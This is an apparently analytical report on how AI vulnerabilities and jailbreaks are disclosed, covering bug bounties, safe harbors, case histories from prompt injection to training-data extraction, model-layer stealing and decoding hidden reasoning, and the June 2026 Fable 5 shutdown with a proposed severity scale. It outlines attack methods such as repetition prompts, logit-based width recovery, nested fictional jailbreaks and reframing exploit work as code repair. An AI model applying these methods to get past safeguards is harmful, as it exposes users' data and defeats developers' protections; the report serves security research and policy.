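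Such a centre would spare finders from having to contact each company separately about jailbreaks, which often transfer between models. But its collection of working attacks on many products would make it an attractive target for thieves. Attacks could also leak from any company that received an early warning.

### Objections and replies

Developers have good reason to fear receiving many worthless reports. Anyone can produce a jailbreak screenshot in minutes, and language models now write convincing reports of flaws that do not exist. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced that they would close their bug bounty. According to pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), they were receiving too many poor reports written by AI, some of which described functions that were not in curl's code. A developer that paid for every jailbreak would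 probably attract many more poor reports.

Companies reject bad reports or penalise the people who send them. Under its code of conduct, HackerOne punishes invented evidence and mass submissions, with a permanent ban for a third offence. Anthropic closes unverified reports written by AI and requires a working demonstration of the flaw. Microsoft can suspend anyone who sends large numbers of reports that no human has checked.

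These penalties weaken the case for refusing all jailbreak reports. A standard form that includes the jailbreak's success rate would let staff reject many weak reports quickly. Developers can also accept reports without paying for them, as OpenAI did with its web form in 2023, which reduces the incentive to send worthless ones. But someone still has to read the reports, and a fabricated success rate is hard to tell from a real one until an engineer repeats the test.

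The other main objection is that a safe harbor would give attackers an excuse. A criminal caught extracting weapons advice could claim to be a researcher. Supporters reply that protection depends on conduct, not on what people call themselves. HackerOne excludes extortion and other bad-faith activity from its safe harbors, and OpenAI and Anthropic deny protection to anyone who attaches threats to a report. A criminal who never intended to report a flaw would find it hard to meet such conditions.

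This answers the legal objection better than the technical one. A lawyer can examine a tester's conduct afterwards, but a monitoring system has to block an account or allow it immediately. Some companies therefore ask testers to identify themselves in advance. Anthropic's public bounty requires a HackerOne email address and a label on each request, while its private programme gives participants a separate version of the model for testing. Microsoft asks testers to put a particular string of letters in their account names.

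A label of this kind lets the developer see whose traffic it is, but it doesn't prove good intentions. It can also distort the test, since a developer could treat labelled accounts differently from ordinary ones. Researchers who want to know how the monitoring system responds to a real attacker would need at least some unlabelled accounts.

### What companies had adopted by late 2026

The most visible progress has been in legal protection. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised research. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* also exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from terms of service that would interfere with it. This exemption brings the policy closer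 to the technical safe harbor in the 2024 proposal than an ordinary promise not to sue would.

The protection applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a shop that builds its chatbot on someone else's model may be unable to authorise tests of that model. Adopting it also does not change what a bounty covers, so a company can protect jailbreakers without paying them.

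Companies also have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas its older safe harbor for conventional security research is on by default in new programmes. HackerOne named no adopters in its launch announcement for the AI version. The AI safe harbor field is blank in the May 2026 record of Anthropic's public bounty. Anthropic had the older safe harbor on a separate disclosure programme, but it closed that programme the same month and moved its reports to the bounty (Anthropic, 2026).

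HackerOne advises companies not to decide by themselves whether a researcher acted in good faith, and says both sides should look to common practice in security research if they disagree. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but the terms of its bounty let it decide by itself. HackerOne evidently does not require customers to adopt the terms it recommends.

Companies can use the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to give independent evaluators free access. Developers also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided that the evaluators follow certain conditions. A developer should not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI,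 Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code.

The code's ban on technical retaliation applies directly to account closures, and its limit on delays is much shorter than OpenAI's 90-day target. But the code was written for outside evaluators, and a student who posts a jailbreak on Reddit may not qualify as one.

AI companies have only partly adopted broad disclosure programmes. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of many harms that its 2023 programme would have rejected, and Anthropic accepts reports of jailbreaks on several subjects. But all four companies in the table exclude most jailbreaks from their public bounties.

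The standard report has progressed from a draft in 2025 to FLARE-AI, the common form that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues designed in 2026. How developers share reports with each other has changed less. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately. The proposed centre would take over that work.

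## Disclosure histories: what happened to particular reports

On 3 May 2022, almost a year before OpenAI opened its first bug bounty, a small AI security firm called Preamble emailed the company about a weakness in GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble had noticed that GPT-3 would follow instructions in text it was only supposed to classify. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, and Preamble sent more examples the next day.

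### Prompt injection in 2022

Preamble kept the finding confidential over the summer. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) credits the public release to Riley Goodside, who posted a demonstration on Twitter in September. Preamble had called the attack "command injection", according to Wikipedia, but people adopted the name "prompt injection", which Simon Willison coined that month.

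By 16 September, Willison (2022) had linked to an Ars Technica article about pranksters who used the attack to derail a GPT-3 bot on Twitter. Preamble published its own account on 22 September, 142 days after its first email, to establish "an accurate historical record".

Preamble's private report got a fast reply, though no fix that stopped Goodside's demonstration. But it gave the firm dated proof that it had been first, which is valuable to a company that sells AI security. By 2023 Preamble was working with OpenAI, according to Tech Monitor. Goodside's post warned everyone who was building products on GPT-3, and within days the attack had a name and press coverage. The post also caused the bot's owners some embarrassment. Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class* argues that the flaw was not a critical threat to customers in 2022, because models then were not connected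 to other systems.

Preamble also says it had designed a defence that marked each token as trusted or untrusted, so that the model would follow commands only from trusted ones. With more time, OpenAI might have built something similar, but later research suggests this would have been difficult. Chatbots already receive labels that separate the developer's text from the user's. Willison (2026) describes experiments by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that a text's style influences models more than its label. Text written in the style of a model's own reasoning could override its training. When the researchers reworded such text without changing its meaning, the attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Four years after Preamble's email, developers still had no general fix, so an embargo of ordinary length would have expired before one was ready.

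### Training data from ChatGPT

On 11 July 2023 Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was working on an unrelated paper when he noticed that asking ChatGPT to repeat something endlessly could make it drop its usual conversational style and produce unrelated text. On 31 July his team found that long passages of this text matched a public dataset of the kind used to train language models, which showed that ChatGPT was reproducing its training data.

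To measure how much of ChatGPT's output was copied from its training data, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, collected nine terabytes of internet text and searched it for that output. They counted a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched exactly. They chose this threshold after checking news articles written after the text was collected. Apart from quotations, the articles shared no run of more than 25 tokens with the collected text, so they doubled that figure to be safe.

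The attack recovered more than 10,000 examples of ChatGPT's training data for about $200. When the attack was most effective, over 5% of ChatGPT's output was copied text, some of which included real people's contact details. The paper estimates that further queries would yield more than ten times as much data. The team's web page, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, gives a higher estimate, suggesting that an attacker with more money could extract about a gigabyte, compared with the several megabytes the team recovered.

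In earlier tests, ChatGPT had seemed to leak unusually little of its training data. Its training as a chatbot kept it from reciting text it had memorised, but that text was still in its weights. The attack made it output memorised text about 150 times as often as ordinary prompting did.

| Step | Date in 2023 | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr notices the strange behaviour | 11 July | — |
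| The team recognises training data | 31 July | 20 |
| The team sends OpenAI a draft paper | 30 August | 30 |
| The team publishes | 28 November | 90 |

The whole process took 140 days, and OpenAI knew about the flaw for the last 90 of them. The team chose the 90-day period because it was standard in software security. In early August, several other people discovered the same odd behaviour, and at least one posted about it on Twitter. Nasr and colleagues note that these people, like the team at first, did not realise where the text came from. The trigger was therefore public for most of the embargo, and anyone who searched the web for a long passage of the output could have worked out its source.

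The embargo gave OpenAI time to block the trigger. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* describes this as fairly straightforward. A filter could reject requests for endless repetition, or further training could teach the model to refuse them. Neither would remove the memorised text, so a different trigger might still release it. The researchers therefore distinguish between patching an exploit (one working attack) and fixing the vulnerability that makes it possible. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later tried this type of attack on a range of AI products and found that one was still vulnerable and most were not.

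### Part of a model, through its public interface

Several of the same researchers later extracted part of a model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20.

The method depends on linear algebra. To choose the next token, a model first converts the text so far into a list of *h* numbers. Its final layer then turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

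*z* = *W* · *g*(*p*)

Here *p* is the prompt, *g*(*p*) is the list of *h* numbers, *z* is the list of scores, and *W* is the final layer, a grid of weights with one row per token and *h* columns. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but *h* is usually a few thousand, so the scores can vary in only *h* independent ways. After an attacker collects about *h* lists of scores from random prompts, each new list is a combination of the earlier ones. The number of lists at which this starts gives *h*, the model's width, which is a clue to its overall size. On Pythia-1.4B, a public model that the team used for practice, this number was 2,048, the correct width. The attacker can also recover *W* from the same lists, except for an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix that multiplies it.

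OpenAI and Google did not show customers these scores, but they let programmers see the probabilities of the most likely tokens and raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The team combined these two features to reconstruct the full list of scores. Finding the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that extracting the final layer as well would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but they did not do it, to keep the weights secure.

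*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) is based on an idea that the team had known since 2020 without seeing a use for it. According to the team's web page, they realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models, built a demonstration in November and notified every service they knew to be vulnerable in December. They also told several popular services that were not vulnerable, in case a variant of the attack worked there. OpenAI gave permission before the team attacked its models and confirmed that the results were correct. The team then deleted the data.

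After 90 days Google limited customers' ability to use the two features in the same request, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. Carlini and colleagues had calculated that the attack was ten times cheaper with both features, so the change made it more expensive but still possible. The change also took away a combination that some programmers found useful. Anthropic had never offered the feature for adjusting scores, so its models were not vulnerable to the attack.

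The paper came out that month with the full method but without the width of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had asked the researchers to withhold. They published the widths of three older models that OpenAI had retired. They defended publication in the impact statement by arguing that the vulnerability "exists whether or not we report on it". They had good evidence for this, because another group had discovered the same weakness at about the same time.

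### Hidden reasoning: one report dismissed, the next acted on

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers hide this text, partly to stop competitors from training models on it. A program that uses such a model through an API still receives the reasoning in encrypted blocks and returns them with its next request, so the model's developer does not have to store them.

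The cryptographer Matthew Green spent a weekend in the spring of 2026 testing encrypted reasoning blocks. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Green, 2026) describes how he copied a block from one account's session into a new session on another account. A social security number from the first session then appeared in the second, where nobody had mentioned it. Green concluded that each company was probably using one key for all its customers. But he couldn't get the models to reveal hidden text when their instructions forbade it, and he described the results as undramatic.

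Green reported his findings through OpenAI's and Anthropic's bug bounty programs. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the problem, and Green sent his scripts too late to change its response. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation. Green took the replies as permission to publish and did so in May, partly "so someone else can try".

In early July tests reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues passed encrypted reasoning from a company's strong model to a weaker model from the same company, then jailbroke the weaker model so that it copied out the reasoning in plain text. The method worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers had no original text to compare with the copies, but on 120 programming problems the copies' lengths closely matched the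 lengths the companies had billed for.

The team then looked for blocks that other people had published without knowing what was inside. It collected 6,708 sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where programmers share code and data, and decoded 315,320 blocks. These contained 367 pieces of personal information and 182 passwords, keys and other credentials. Much of the personal information belonged to invented people in test scenarios, but real users' sessions alone contained 62 API keys and 33 passwords. About one session in 20 leaked something sensitive.

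Some owners asked an AI agent to clean up their sessions before publication, but the model sometimes listed the secrets in its hidden reasoning while working out what to remove. Of 704 sensitive items in the reasoning from real sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation.

Before publishing, Panfilov and colleagues sent full technical details to the affected companies, Microsoft and Hugging Face. All the model providers acknowledged the report, and afterwards the attacks no longer worked. The paper gives no date for the notice, but Willison wrote about the published paper on 11 August, no more than about six weeks after the July tests. The researchers deleted the recovered secrets as soon as they had classified and counted them. Snyk, the security company that contributed to the project, published a summary, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026).

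Both reports concerned the same weakness. The second included a working attack and a count of exposed passwords, and it also showed that competitors could read the models' hidden reasoning for very little money. Decoding 10,000 long blocks from Claude would have cost about $720 at the time. This gave the companies a commercial reason to act, in addition to protecting their customers' privacy. Willison was a little sorry about the fix, because the paper had given outsiders a rare look at how these models reason.

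Panfilov and colleagues write that the companies told Green they saw no security implications. By Green's own account, only Anthropic said this. OpenAI had failed to reproduce the result, so working scripts in the first message might have changed its answer.

The companies could also fix the problem by tying each block to one customer, conversation or model and rejecting it anywhere else. Anthropic had evidently done something similar already for Claude Fable 5, whose blocks did not work in the company's other models. But a fix on the companies' servers does not remove the blocks that people have already posted. The researchers advise anyone who publishes such sessions to delete the blocks first if the agent had access to private information.

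### Reports through CERT/CC

Well-known research groups can usually find the right person at OpenAI, but SC Media reports that David Kuszmar, who discovered a jailbreak of GPT-4o in November 2024, went to CERT/CC after failing to reach the company directly. According to Heise's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI had referred him to Bugcrowd, where its bounty excluded jailbreaks, and the FBI and other American agencies showed no interest.

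CERT/CC, acting as mediator, notified OpenAI on 16 December and published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) 45 days later, on 30 January. The jailbreak confused the model about which period of history a conversation was set in. CERT/CC's staff reproduced it several times. ChatGPT deleted their message for breaking its rules, but then still answered it. Few jailbreaks from a single finder get this kind of independent confirmation. OpenAI thanked Kuszmar in a statement, and CERT/CC recorded that the company had mitigated the flaw.

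The 45-day deadline comes from CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which normally requires publication at that point even if no fix exists. CERT/CC adopted the rule in 2000, and some security experts thought it too slow. One of them, Alan Paller, told Government Technology that waiting helped attackers because "the bad guys don't need 45 days". He also conceded that no policy could satisfy both sides.

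A second notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), covered much more of the industry. Kuszmar had reported a jailbreak that nested one fictional scenario inside another, as Adversa AI had done in 2022, and CERT/CC listed eight companies' chatbots as affected. Jacob Liddle had reported another, which affected seven of the eight. It asked a chatbot how it should not reply and then moved between ordinary and forbidden questions. Almost identical wording worked on all the affected chatbots.

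CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published its notice on 25 April. The first five companies had 50 days to respond and X had 17. The notice lists Microsoft's Copilot as an affected product but doesn't include the date CERT/CC told Microsoft.

In CERT/CC's notice about Kuszmar's jailbreak, only DeepSeek's entry contains a statement. The company called the report a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in its system's architecture, and it promised to keep improving its safeguards. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" but also listed it among the affected companies in the same notice. CERT/CC added that various companies had changed their services, but did not name them.

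A neutral body such as CERT/CC can reach many developers at once and publish even if they stay silent, but it could not make them reply. Its form had developers choose between "affected" and "not affected", which suited jailbreaks badly. DeepSeek could reasonably think that its model was no more affected by these jailbreaks than by many others. CERT/CC rated the two jailbreaks as low in severity on their own and was more concerned that they worked on almost every system.

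### Pliny the Liberator's change of practice

Pliny, the jailbreaker whose claims about Fable 5 Anthropic disputed, usually publishes findings immediately. Within about a day of OpenAI releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Pliny announced on X that the models would give instructions for drugs, weapons and malware. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) notes that Pliny did this publicly even though OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 contest for reports of new risks in those models.

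A private report would have achieved little in that case, because anyone could download gpt-oss and OpenAI could not change the copies that people already had. OpenAI could have used the report to train a later model, but a public post served that purpose equally well. Anthropic, by contrast, ran Fable 5 on its own servers and could alter the model's safeguards at any time. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) reports that Pliny still posted the alleged bypass soon after the launch.

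In July 2026 Pliny announced a method said to work on all leading models, but withheld it for a disclosure period, fearing that publication would lead to more bans on models. A month earlier, a reported jailbreak had led the US government to order restrictions that took Fable 5 offline.

Researchers usually delay disclosure to protect users from attackers, but Pliny worried about the government's reaction, which could deprive users of a model even if no attacker ever used the method. A disclosure period might reduce that risk by letting developers show they had responded. It does not make a general weakness easier to repair, and a method that works on every leading model probably exploits one. Outsiders also cannot check that the method works as widely as Pliny says while the details remain private.

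### When to publish

| Finder | Developer told | Made public | Delay | Position at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble, prompt injection | 3 May 2022 | 22 September 2022, after Goodside's post | 142 days | No general fix |
| Nasr and colleagues, training data | 30 August 2023 | 28 November 2023 | 90 days | Trigger easy to block, memorised text still in the model |
| Carlini and colleagues, final layer | December 2023 | March 2024 | About 90 days | Interfaces changed, attack more expensive |
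| Kuszmar through CERT/CC, one jailbreak | 16 December 2024 | 30 January 2025 | 45 days | Mitigated |
| Kuszmar and Liddle through CERT/CC, two jailbreaks | 6 March to 8 April 2025 | 25 April 2025 | 17 to 50 days | Some services changed |
| Green, replayed reasoning | By May 2026 | May 2026 | No date published | No fix |
| Panfilov and colleagues, decoded reasoning | No date published | August 2026 | No date published | Attacks no longer worked |

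The academic teams in these cases handled disclosure similarly, although no rule required it. They told every company they thought was affected, as Zou's group had done with its transferable jailbreaks in 2023. They kept and revealed only as much private data as they needed to demonstrate the flaw, and they published the method after the companies had time to respond.

Whether delaying publication is worth it depends on how quickly the developer can fix the flaw and how many attackers already know about it. Suppose criminals who have found a flaw harm one user a day, and publication would raise this to five. If the developer needs 90 days to fix the flaw in private, the criminals harm 90 users in that time. Immediate publication would result in fewer victims only if it led to a fix in under 18 days. If no fix is possible, a 90-day embargo spares four users a day until it ends and attacks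 increase. Meanwhile, other companies keep building products that contain the flaw.

The case for delay applies well to the two attacks that developers could stop by changing an interface. Carlini's team lost nothing by waiting until Google and OpenAI had acted, and immediate publication would have given competitors a cheap way to measure the two companies' models. Panfilov's team had a method for reading strangers' passwords, and posting it in July would have exposed people who did not know they were at risk and could not have protected themselves in time.

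The case for immediate publication applies better to prompt injection. A warning let developers limit what their products allowed the model to do without waiting for a fix from OpenAI, and Preamble delayed that warning by more than four months by staying silent. The jailbreaks that CERT/CC handled fall in between. A developer could block the reported wording in 45 days, but versions of the fictional scenarios behind it had worked since 2022.

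Supporters of immediate publication also argue that companies ignore private reports. According to Tech Monitor, Vaibhav Kumar heard nothing from OpenAI about his jailbreak until his prompts had spread on Reddit and Twitter. Green's and Kuszmar's experiences with OpenAI also support this complaint. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* lists a company's failure to respond, or its denial that a flaw exists, among the reasons to publish early, so Green's post was within the custom of coordinated disclosure. The post led other researchers to prove that the problem was serious. It also showed attackers where to look at least a month before anyone fixed the flaw, though nobody has reported that any attackers did so.

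The case for lasting secrecy is strongest for a universal jailbreak that gives real help with biological weapons. If the developer cannot remove the weakness, publishing the exact wording at any date helps attackers and is of little value to anyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic apply this reasoning in their private bounties. But secrets of this kind tend not to last. Other people found Preamble's attack within about four months and Nasr's within about one, and a second group discovered Carlini's independently. These cases may exaggerate the danger, since a flaw that nobody rediscovers or publishes never enters the record, but a developer that relies on one finder's silence is still taking a considerable risk.

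Finders can also keep part of a discovery secret indefinitely and publish the rest. Carlini's team withheld the width of GPT-3.5 but explained how to measure it, so other developers could protect their models without learning anything about OpenAI's. CERT/CC described the jailbreaks by type and left out the prompts. Withholding the prompt works less well for a simple jailbreak, because a reader who knows the type may be able to write a working prompt in a few minutes. Finders have much less reason to withhold details once a discrete fix is in place. In August, after the attack had stopped working, Willison published the exact prompt that Panfilov's team had used on Claude's weakest model.

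## The Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026 and the attempt to grade severity

OpenAI and Google responded to researchers' reports in 2023 and 2024 by changing a filter or an interface, and kept their models online. In June 2026, however, a report about Claude Fable 5 ended with Anthropic switching the model off for everyone, three days after its release. The report came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. Amazon also sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so it had far more to lose from a shutdown than a small security firm looking for publicity.

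### Testing before the launch

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has strong hacking abilities, and only a small group of organisations that defend important software could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Amazon was one of the programme's first members. The public could use Fable 5, but its classifiers passed cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

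At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. Another testing partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about hacking, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none.

The UK AI Security Institute got further, making progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test, according to Anthropic. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, adds from the model card that the institute had a jailbreak for single messages within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic's statement on 12 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak could still have been accurate if the institute's method did not yet cover a wide enough range of attacks. But anyone who read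 only that statement would have got too favourable a picture of the tests.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon's researchers promptly told Anthropic about their finding, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

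Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. In either version, the government heard about the flaw within two days of the model's release, which left Anthropic almost no time to respond privately.

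The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to withdraw the model, with no details of the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval.

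American export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 pm it had shut off both models for everybody.

Officials reasoned that if American researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They exempted other companies' models because, as one official told Axios, none surpassed the level Mythos had set. Another source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said fixing the flaw or pausing access would have prevented the order.

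Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic before Amazon called. Herrera and Nolan cite reporting by *The Washington Post* that Anthropic had approved about 50 more organisations to use Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, though a source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a telecommunications company soon after the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report may therefore have hastened a decision that some officials already wanted.

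Both the industry and people who favour regulation criticised the order. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed export law for models that people use only through an online service. Senator Mark Warner accepted that some models might need export controls, but told CyberScoop that such decisions required clear rules and consistent standards. He also questioned whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had influenced the order.

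### Bypass or routine repair?

Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who had created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. She described the report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

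Moussouris considered this to be routine defensive work, because security teams find, fix and test flaws every day. She argued that no developer could remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

The scripts are the hardest part to classify. To test a repair, a programmer often attacks the old version of the program to confirm the flaw is real, then the new version to confirm it is gone. The first attack is a proof of concept, and a criminal could use it against anyone who has not installed the repair. Amazon's concerns centred on this ability, according to people familiar with them cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, adds that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for targets.

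Anthropic said on 12 June that the technique had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then tested whether an attacker would gain anything from this. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not dangerous, because a criminal could have got them from other models.

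It is weaker evidence about the technique itself, because the same rewording might have worked on a harder flaw that Haiku would miss. Officials feared that people could reach the abilities that made Mythos special. Amazon's researchers had used known and planted flaws, so their results could not show whether the rewording would work on harder ones. A better test would have given Fable 5 code with obscure flaws that weaker models had failed to find.

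Moussouris was well qualified to judge the report, but Anthropic had chosen her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. An administration source objected to her as a "radical Democrat". That objection has no bearing on her technical account, which Anthropic's later description mostly supports.

Many other security professionals opposed the controls in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatures on the evening of 14 June. Kahn reported about 100 on 15 June, and Axios reported nearly 150 on 16 June. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the controls would hurt defenders while China's models kept improving.

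Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had signed without reading Amazon's paper. The number of signatures is evidence of how widely the profession disliked the controls, but it is little evidence of what the researchers had found. The signatories' statements about other models were more credible because many of them used those models at work.

### A new classifier and its cost

The government began to relax the order on 26 June, when it approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes these organisations as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

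By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre, had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to models and safeguards for testing, and to notify it promptly of significant jailbreaks.

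The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report, so another way of disguising the same request might get past the classifier more often. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people when attacks are rare. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier catches 99% of these attacks but wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests. It would interrupt about 100 legitimate requests for every attack it stopped.

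Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful. Anthropic had shown that it could block the behaviour, but its admission about false alarms supports her argument. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complained that defenders were now being sent to a weaker model for everyday work. She wrote that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos, so those most in need of help would get less of it.

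Two months later Anthropic reversed much of the restriction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, states that all users may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The classifiers still block searches in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, Fable 5.1 identified flaws in source code and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic's policy now permits both. By September, Anthropic therefore allowed much of what Amazon had reported in June as a bypass.

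### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In June, Anthropic and the government had no common measure of how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version soon after Fable 5 returned. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to represent several times more danger than the one below it.

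An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes. The last column gives an unofficial, illustrative rating of Amazon's finding on each axis, based on the accounts of Anthropic and Moussouris.

| Axis | What the assessor asks | What scores low | What scores high | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Weaker models or ordinary tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
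| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks | Above zero, since it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt | Fairly high, though the scripts took manual work |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted finder | Already public or very easy to guess | High, since it was a simple rewording |

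The assessor starts with capability gain. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. Assessors may raise this level but never lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick remedy, if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another, or if a single output is serious enough to need a response.

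Being able to raise a level matters because adding scores can hide differences in severity. A technique that scores 4 for capability gain, the maximum, and 0 on the other axes has the same total as one that scores 1 for capability gain and a total of 3 on the others. The first might reveal a single devastating flaw in software that banks use, while the second might only save a beginner some time.

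Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool used in a vast number of programs. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the jailbreak would rate high, because the attacker would have gained a way into countless systems. If someone jailbroke a model to find Log4Shell today, the model would be doing the same thing, but the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would rate CJS-0, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it.

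This makes sense for deciding which report to handle first, but the capability gain from any particular jailbreak falls as other companies release stronger models. If every developer measures its own jailbreaks against its rivals' models, all of them could report low scores while attackers' abilities keep growing. The scale measures only how much one jailbreak adds to the danger, so someone else has to track the total danger.

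Discoverability affects finders more directly. A jailbreak scores zero on this axis while a trusted finder keeps it secret and gets the full score once it is public, so a finder can raise its severity by posting it on social media. The higher score reflects a real increase in risk, but it also gives developers another argument for keeping finders quiet.

### Who should do the scoring

A developer that grades its own flaws has an interest in low scores, especially after a government has shut down a model over a flaw. Anthropic helped write a scale on which its own test results would put Amazon's finding at the lowest level. This does not make the scale wrong, since nearly any sensible measure would consider what attackers can already do. But if an assessor had given the finding even one point for capability gain, its high scores on the other axes would also have counted.

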